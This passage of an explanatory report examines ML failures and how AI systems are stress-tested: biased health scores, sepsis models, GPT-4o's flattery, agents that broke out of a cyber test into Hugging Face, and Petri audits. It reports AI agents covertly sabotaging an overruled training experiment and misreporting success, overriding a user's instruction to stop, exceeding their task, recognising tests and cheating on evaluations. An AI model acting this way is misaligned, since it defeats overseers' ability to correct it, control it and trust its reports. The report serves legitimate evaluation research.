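By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The large academic hospital in the study automatically referred patients who scored above the 97th percentile to its care programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

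At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts could understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An inspector would have found accurate bills and no race column among the algorithm's inputs. Even a standard fairness test, which checks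 whether predicted and actual costs match for each group, would have shown little wrong.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same records, changing only the target. They tested each model on patients they had kept out of training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
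|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Evidence from a deployed system is rarely this clear. The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made the prediction of costs somewhat worse.

People often quote a larger figure from the same study, that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the conditions patients had in the year the score was predicting, which could not have been known when the score was calculated. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

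Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. They made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or training process. They then began working with the company on a better target for a future version, but warned that other developers might respond differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for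 predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses the cost score as its example of label bias and has reviewers check whether a model's target is a suitable stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the repair as a change to the data, specifically the labels. This counts as data governance only under the broad definition, which includes assumptions about what the data measure.

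### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

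*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It detected 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it detected. Only 183 of the patients with an alert, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

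Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the researchers' alert threshold. A different threshold would change the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not the main result, the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Two of Epic's decisions about the labels seem to explain much of the gap, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised,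 at the time they recognised it.

The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the score rises fifteen minutes later. The resulting alert looks accurate in the records, but it gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers therefore left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Singh also said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Part of the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore comes from the different definitions rather than from worse performance at an unfamiliar hospital.

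Unfamiliar patients probably mattered too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases, but results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

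### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The second row of the table uses thresholds that catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Range across the four health systems | First model | Second model |
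|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model did better at every site. It is harder to say why, because Epic replaced the type of model, addressed earlier concerns about its method and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients, which all four health systems did. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better labels, or how well the new model performs without local fine-tuning.

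Hospitals still cannot accept the result without checking it. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold might miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model cannot give reliable scores that early. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these cases, so the measured accuracy is higher than a doctor in the emergency department would find.

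Measured performance also depends heavily on whether the evaluation counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second model's AUROC was 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. A patient-level test may use the highest score from a patient's whole stay, so one high score can count as a success no matter how many others were uninformative. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a nurse, who has to decide how to respond to the current score.

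Even the improved labels depend on what doctors do. The 2026 study's definition of sepsis requires orders for both a culture and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert might also prompt a doctor to place the orders that later make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new model came into use, which suggests that this effect was small.

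As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second model, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan results.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an account of the causes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

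The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It noted that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and Gao and colleagues had shown in experiments that optimising for a proxy can make the true result worse.

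OpenAI's account gives no indication that the ratings were corrupt. A model could learn to flatter even from a database that recorded every click correctly, with its time and origin. The broad definition of data governance would require someone to document the assumption that a thumbs-up stands for a helpful answer, and a reviewer might have objected to it. But OpenAI already knew that ratings are imperfect, and the failure seems to have depended on a training decision about how much weight to give them relative to the other signals.

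Like the ratings, the tests before release did not reveal the flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, since none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

OpenAI then promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests, which used prompts it had designed to provoke them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

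### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

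METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, the incident resembles the reward-hacking experiments, in which models exploit flaws in a scoring rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had warned in February that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

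METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so its finding is poor evidence about which part of their training produced that behaviour. The training data may have been at fault, but the most direct failure was that agents in a supposedly isolated test could reach another company's systems, and checks on training datasets don't cover that. Data governance includes rules about access to data, and Hugging Face's were breached, but stronger safeguards there would have protected only one possible target.

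OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. After another incident during a training run in September, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it had more safeguards.

### Practitioners who blamed the data

The best evidence on the other side comes from people who build systems. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The practitioners worked in fields such as health, farming and conservation, where mistakes can be serious.

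The researchers looked for what they called data cascades, in which an early data problem leads to others that build up over time. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. The cascades were usually slow to appear and hard to see, but often avoidable. The table shows how many practitioners had encountered each main cause.

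| Cause of a data cascade | Practitioners affected |
|---|---|
| Data that did not prepare the model for physical conditions | 54.7% |
| Too little knowledge of the field in which people would use the system | 43.4% |
| Conflicting incentives, such as little reward for data work | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

One practitioner described how a drop of oil or water on a medical image could cause a model to predict cancer. Inspecting the images as they came in from the clinic, or collecting training images under the same conditions, could have prevented this. Sound data practice would have helped many of these projects, which are probably more typical of ordinary machine learning than a frontier laboratory's work is.

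The 92% is the share of practitioners who had ever encountered a data cascade, not the share of failures that data caused. Someone who had seen ten projects fail, only one of them because of data, would still count toward the 92%. The interviews were also about data, so they would have brought out fewer stories about a badly chosen loss or an unlucky random seed.

Some of the causes also produce problems outside the narrow definition. A team that knows too little about medicine may label images wrongly or choose the wrong thing to predict. A dirty lens is a quality problem if the team could have cleaned it, and a distribution shift if the team trained its model on images from a clean laboratory.

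### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the cases by the narrow and broad definitions of data governance. Some entries are judgements that a reasonable auditor could dispute.

| Case | Data at fault, narrow definition | Data at fault, broad definition | Failure mode | Check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | No, the bills were accurate | Yes, cost was a poor measure of need | Misspecification | Compare the health of patients with equal scores |
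| First sepsis model | Partly, billing codes were unreliable labels | Yes, the labels also followed doctors' suspicions | Misspecification and distribution shift | Have doctors review a sample of labels, then test locally using only scores from before doctors acted |
| GPT-4o update | No sign of it | Partly, ratings were a poor measure of helpfulness | Misspecification | Test for flattery before release |
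| Hugging Face break-in | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably misspecification, with a failure of containment | Test the isolation, and watch for agents that leave the task |
| Data cascades | Often | Usually | Several, including brittleness and distribution shift | Inspect data on site with people who know the field |

The broad definition brings the health score fully within data governance and the GPT-4o update partly within it, but it is less clear that such governance would have prevented either failure. The makers of cost-based scores had never hidden that the scores predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had even used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. A document stating that cost stood for need would have recorded what the industry already believed. The failure became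 visible only when someone compared the scores with patients' health, a comparison that requires a trained model as well as a dataset.

A quality check before training could have found part of the problem with the first sepsis model. ETSI's label-quality metric compares labels with answers that experts have validated. Doctors could have reviewed a few hundred records to estimate how often the billing codes were wrong. The metric would probably not have revealed the timing error unless someone had also asked the doctors when each patient fell ill.

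### How a failure gets on record

These cases became public because the health score's auditors had unusually complete data, Michigan's researchers could test a commercial model on their own patients, millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery for themselves, and Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it. If a model performs slightly worse for patients at a small clinic, the problem may never be noticed.

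The selection also biases public records against data governance. If a clerk notices that a contractor has reported blood values in the wrong unit and corrects them before training, no failure occurs and nobody writes a paper about it. Public records will therefore include few of the failures that good data practice prevents and many that it misses, so they cannot show what share of possible failures data governance stops.

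The records also don't show how common each kind of failure is. The Michigan study covers 38,455 stays for one model in one hospital, but nobody has a comparable count of all the models in use and how many of them fail. On deliberate misuse, Bengio and colleagues find that harms such as AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Three of the four prominent cases involve a poor proxy, but this does not establish that most failures come from poor proxies.

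The credibility of an explanation also depends on who gives it. Obermeyer and colleagues took no money from the algorithm's maker and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. The explanation for GPT-4o's flattery comes from OpenAI, which had the best information but also an interest in how the public understood the mistake. OpenAI was fairly candid about the warnings it ignored, which makes its account more credible, but outsiders cannot test that account by removing the thumbs-up ratings from training and seeing whether the flattery goes away.

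Retraining of that kind is often the only way to separate causes that act together. Suppose neither adding the ratings nor weakening the main reward signal would have caused the flattery alone. Undoing either change would then have prevented it, so engineers could correctly blame either the data or the training. The causes of the sepsis model's lower accuracy at Michigan are similarly hard to separate, since its labels, its inputs and the differences between hospitals could all have contributed. Among these cases, only the health score has a published experiment that changed one suspected cause and kept the rest of the training fixed.

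## Stress tests and what they can establish

A stress test is an attempt to show that a model fails a stated requirement. D'Amour and colleagues call such a requirement a contract, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could refute. The ordinary held-out test checks only one contract, that the model will make few errors on average on new cases from the training distribution. A hospital needs more from a risk score. It might require the score to work equally well for patients who live far away, or to ignore the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness in general terms, so someone has to write down specific requirements before anyone can test for it.

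### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the model's performance in each part. The hospital could split its held-out patients by where they live and check how well the scores match doctors' judgements of need in each group. The score might correctly place 90% of town patients in the upper or lower half for need, but only 60% of patients from outlying villages. If villagers make up 5% of the patients, the overall figure would be 88.5%, and the problem would be missed without the split. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of Black and White patients with equal scores was a test of this kind. Stratified tests need no new patients, but they work only for features the hospital has recorded and for groups large enough to give a reliable figure.

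A shifted test measures average performance on cases that differ from the training distribution in a particular way, such as the damaged images in ImageNet-C. The hospital could test its score on records created after it moved routine blood tests to the night shift.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a shifted test on genetic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Some variants nearly always occur together, so a score can use one as a stand-in for another. They used data from mostly British participants to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with different stand-ins. The scores did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British ones. A score's accuracy on the British group hardly predicted its accuracy on the non-British group, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

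A contrastive test changes one thing about a single input and checks whether the output responds as it should. The hospital could copy a patient's record, move the blood test from three in the morning to ten, and compare the two scores. Such a test can reveal effects that disappear in an average. If the change raised half the scores and lowered the other half, overall accuracy might stay the same even though many patients gained or lost a nurse.

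The requirement can also concern the direction of a change. Vallon and colleagues, for example, tested the rule that predicted survival should never improve as a tumour's stage rises. They tried two types of model on the same records, and both broke the rule, in very different ways. Because they averaged the predictions over patients, this was close to a contrastive test but not strictly one. Changing one value at a time can produce a record that no real patient would have, and a strange prediction for such a record may not matter.

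### Searching for the worst case

All these tests use cases chosen in advance, whereas a worst-case search uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. Programs run such searches against image classifiers, as in the attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard. Developers call it red-teaming when people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The hospital could ask a few clerks to get a healthy patient into the top 500 using only diagnosis codes they could defend. If one of them managed it in an afternoon, the hospital would know that the ranking is easy to manipulate, which thousands of randomly chosen records would probably not have shown.

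A stress test can prove that a fault exists, but if it finds none, it shows only that the particular attack failed. Stronger attacks later broke many published defences for image classifiers, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Such attacks have also broken most defences against prompt injection.

The success rate of a search for a fault depends on how skilled the searchers are and how long they try, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

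### Proving that no small change works

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. Cohen and colleagues showed how to obtain one for almost any image classifier with a method called randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and gives the answer that the classifier chooses most often.

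Let p_A be the probability that the classifier chooses the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

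This number can be derived from the case with two possible answers. Among all classifiers that get 90% of the noisy copies right, the easiest to attack has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the copies to fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the image. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Every other classifier that gets 90% of the copies right withstands at least as large a change.

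If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 could alter a single value by 163 of the usual 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each. Spread evenly over all the values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture, it would alter each by less than half a step. The main RobustBench test allows an attacker to change every value in a much smaller picture by 8 steps. That change can have a length of about 1.7, so this certificate would not cover it.

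Cohen and colleagues measured how many ImageNet pictures a smoothed classifier could get right with a certificate of a given size. They chose the amount of noise separately for each size.

| Certified size of change | Correct with certificate | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The method must also estimate the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this sampling error by designing the network so that its output can change only at a limited rate. If a score f(x) has the correct sign and can change by at most K per unit of input, no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse the sign. They built networks of this kind with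 one to two billion parameters, far larger than earlier ones, and certified accuracy was still rising with size.

Even a perfect certificate covers only one kind of change around one input. It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong, so a score that predicts bills could have a certificate for every patient. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that take both pictures and text, but it covers only changes to the picture, and extending the guarantee to text in a useful way will require new ideas. In the hospital's score, adding one diagnosis code changes an input from 0 to 1, which is a change of length 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 would therefore not rule out the department's coding trick.

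### Audits by other language models

Testers of language models must examine long conversations and sequences of actions, which are too varied for certificates of this kind. Many now use Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025. A tester writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing a situation to explore. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

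Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for models that were current in January. Two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model, which produced 362 transcripts per model, and three judges from different companies scored them all. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic was comparing its own models with competitors', and one of the judges was Claude Opus 4.5, though the other two judges reduce the risk of favouritism. The absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many of the seeds give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

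A later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), used Petri to look more closely at a few failures. It put an agent in a fictional AI company whose managers had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment meant to remove some of a model's internal representations during training. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote zeros over the file that specified what to remove, so that the training would finish normally without removing anything. It then reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

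The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. Most of those ten interfered openly in some runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20.

These results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro could sabotage work covertly and did so repeatedly in this situation. They are much weaker evidence that the other models are safer. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario by testing versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have brought out the same behaviour in a model that seemed safe here. The audit also does not show whether the behaviour came from the training data, the reward or something else.

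### Testing the written rules

A requirement can itself be faulty. Some developers publish a specification, a long document that describes how their models should behave, and use it in training. If two of its rules conflict, no model can obey both, however carefully the developer prepares the training examples.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests for which the two values in a pair favour different responses. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs, so following the instruction conflicts with giving sound business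 advice.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the standard deviation of the ratings to measure disagreement. Of 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The twelve models were not all trained on the same specification, so disagreement alone does not show that a specification is faulty. The researchers therefore had three language models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of cases where the models mostly agreed and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that obeys them. For example, the Model Spec tells models to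 assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving out risky information. A request from someone who might be a legitimate researcher can make it impossible to do both fully.

The judges were not very reliable, however. They agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48% of answers and OpenAI's o3 with 36%. The researchers blame much of this on unclear wording in the Model Spec. That is plausible, but unclear wording also makes the judges' verdicts harder to trust.

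In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of contradictions in a specification. Models may disagree because they were trained differently, and they may agree despite a contradiction because they all resolve it in the same way. The researchers therefore examined the text of the Model Spec directly. They divided it into 405 rules, grouped related ones, and had a language model look for a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy two rules of equal authority.

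This produced 13 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks for comments on a piece of code and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user did not ask for, and another normally requires code to run. If the original contains a syntax error, the model has to break one of these rules. The gap between five contradictions and 70,000 disagreements is smaller than it looks, because the 70,000 figure is a count of requests and includes differences of taste, training and interpretation.

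A model may break a rule even when the rule is clear. *BMMS* (2026) reports that, under pressure, GPT-4o broke 41.5% of the Model Spec's hard constraints and the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7%. Two Claude models, whose developer did not write the document, broke 22.0% and 23.2%. A developer therefore needs to test both whether the document is clear and whether the model follows it.

### What no failures means

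Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees none can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. For a service with ten million uses a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show it. If the model failed once in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day, a test of 3,000 trials would still find no failures about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

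The same calculation applies to the ten models that never hid sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' tests. Each model had 20 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of hidden sabotage in that scenario at about 14%. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the bound to 1.5%, but only for the average of the ten models, and one model's rate could be well above it.

The bound also applies only if the trials resemble real use. Three thousand slight rewordings of one question provide much less information than 3,000 different questions. The bound does not cover attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random.

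Stress tests can make better use of a limited number of trials. Suppose a model fails only on a difficult kind of request that makes up 1% of its use. If testers run all 3,000 trials on requests of that kind and see no failures, the bound of 0.1% applies to only the 100,000 such requests the model receives each day, which means up to 100 failures. That limit is a hundred times lower than the one from testing ordinary requests. But it depends on the testers being right about which requests are difficult, which random sampling does not require.

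### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would act the same way in real use. Lynch and colleagues say that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, citing a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

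Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic Petri's audits seem to models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Some models state in their output that they suspect a test, which happened about a fifth of the time in one earlier set of audits. This figure is a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The researchers therefore also showed each model an audit transcript next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

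They then tried to improve the audits. The auditor drafted several versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticised them and picked the one most like real use.

| Model under test | Ordinary audit judged more realistic | Improved audit judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

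The improved audits were more convincing, but all the models could still usually identify them. The comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a model asked to look for signs of a test may detect some that it would otherwise ignore. Audits also often involve unusual or dramatic situations, which a model could recognise as less typical without concluding that it was being tested.

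More realistic audits also produced different findings. The judges' scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 had often reacted to obvious wrongdoing with drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, but the more realistic audits seldom included wrongdoing that obvious. The scores may have changed because the models faced different situations, so the changes do not show that the models had behaved well in the ordinary audits because they recognised a test.

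Recognizing a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model's. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show that suspicion had any effect, but a model might well sabotage an experiment because it treats the experiment as fictional.

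Making a test more realistic can also make it less sensitive. When Anthropic revised Petri's seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, Claude models expressed suspicion of being tested about half as often. But some models also took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the opportunities were harder to notice. A lower score after such a change may mean only that the model missed the opportunity to act.

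### Models that cheat

A model can also get a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 on the same answers, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

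The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, completes three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 43% if the tester leaves those runs out. Only the 60% rate is above the 50% that defines the time horizon, so the model would get credit for tasks of this length only if cheating counted as success.

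There is no obviously right way to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model, the cheating may matter more than the ability, and a single ability score does not show it. Testers can notice cheating only if they look at how the model reached its result, and even then they may miss subtler cases.

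### Failures nobody thought to test

All of these tests begin with someone's idea of what might go wrong. The hospital would test whether its score depended on the hour of a blood test only if somebody had thought of that possibility. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o after tests that did not check for flattery. Such cases support the objection that stress tests find only what their designers imagine.

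Adaptive testers can find more than a fixed list of questions can, because they can follow up on whatever a model does. An open-ended scenario from Lynch and colleagues revealed two opposite failures. In it, the founder of a failing company asks an agent for help that would hide a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from the company's records. In another, it recognised the fraud, passed information from the founder's computer to a lawyer, and warned investors after he had told it to stop.

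Stress tests still depend on someone choosing the scenario. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reduces this dependence by starting from records of real, harmless coding sessions, which an auditor continues over several turns. The situations therefore come partly from what people actually do with agents, but the auditor and judge still have to recognise failures when they occur.

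Outside testers bring different ideas and have less reason to want a good result. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI later built an addition to Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. This makes the tool more independent, but if many organisations start from the same seeds and judges, they will probably miss some of the same failures. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had more independent evidence, from their own patients.

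Monitoring a system in use depends least on testers imagining failures in advance, because the users supply the cases. It can also detect failures too rare for any practical test to find. A fault that occurs once in a million uses would appear about ten times a day in a service used ten million times a day. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a test before release captures only one moment, while models continue to meet new inputs and people find new uses for them. They compare AI with aviation and medicine, which have long had systems for reporting accidents and side effects. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be monitored and serious incidents to be reported, but the United States has no general requirement of this kind.

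Monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached someone, and only if someone can recognise it. A patient who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot may complain, but if a patient's risk score is too low, she never gets a call from a nurse, and nothing in the hospital's log of scores would look wrong. To find such patients, the hospital would have to follow up some of those it did not enrol and check how ill they became.
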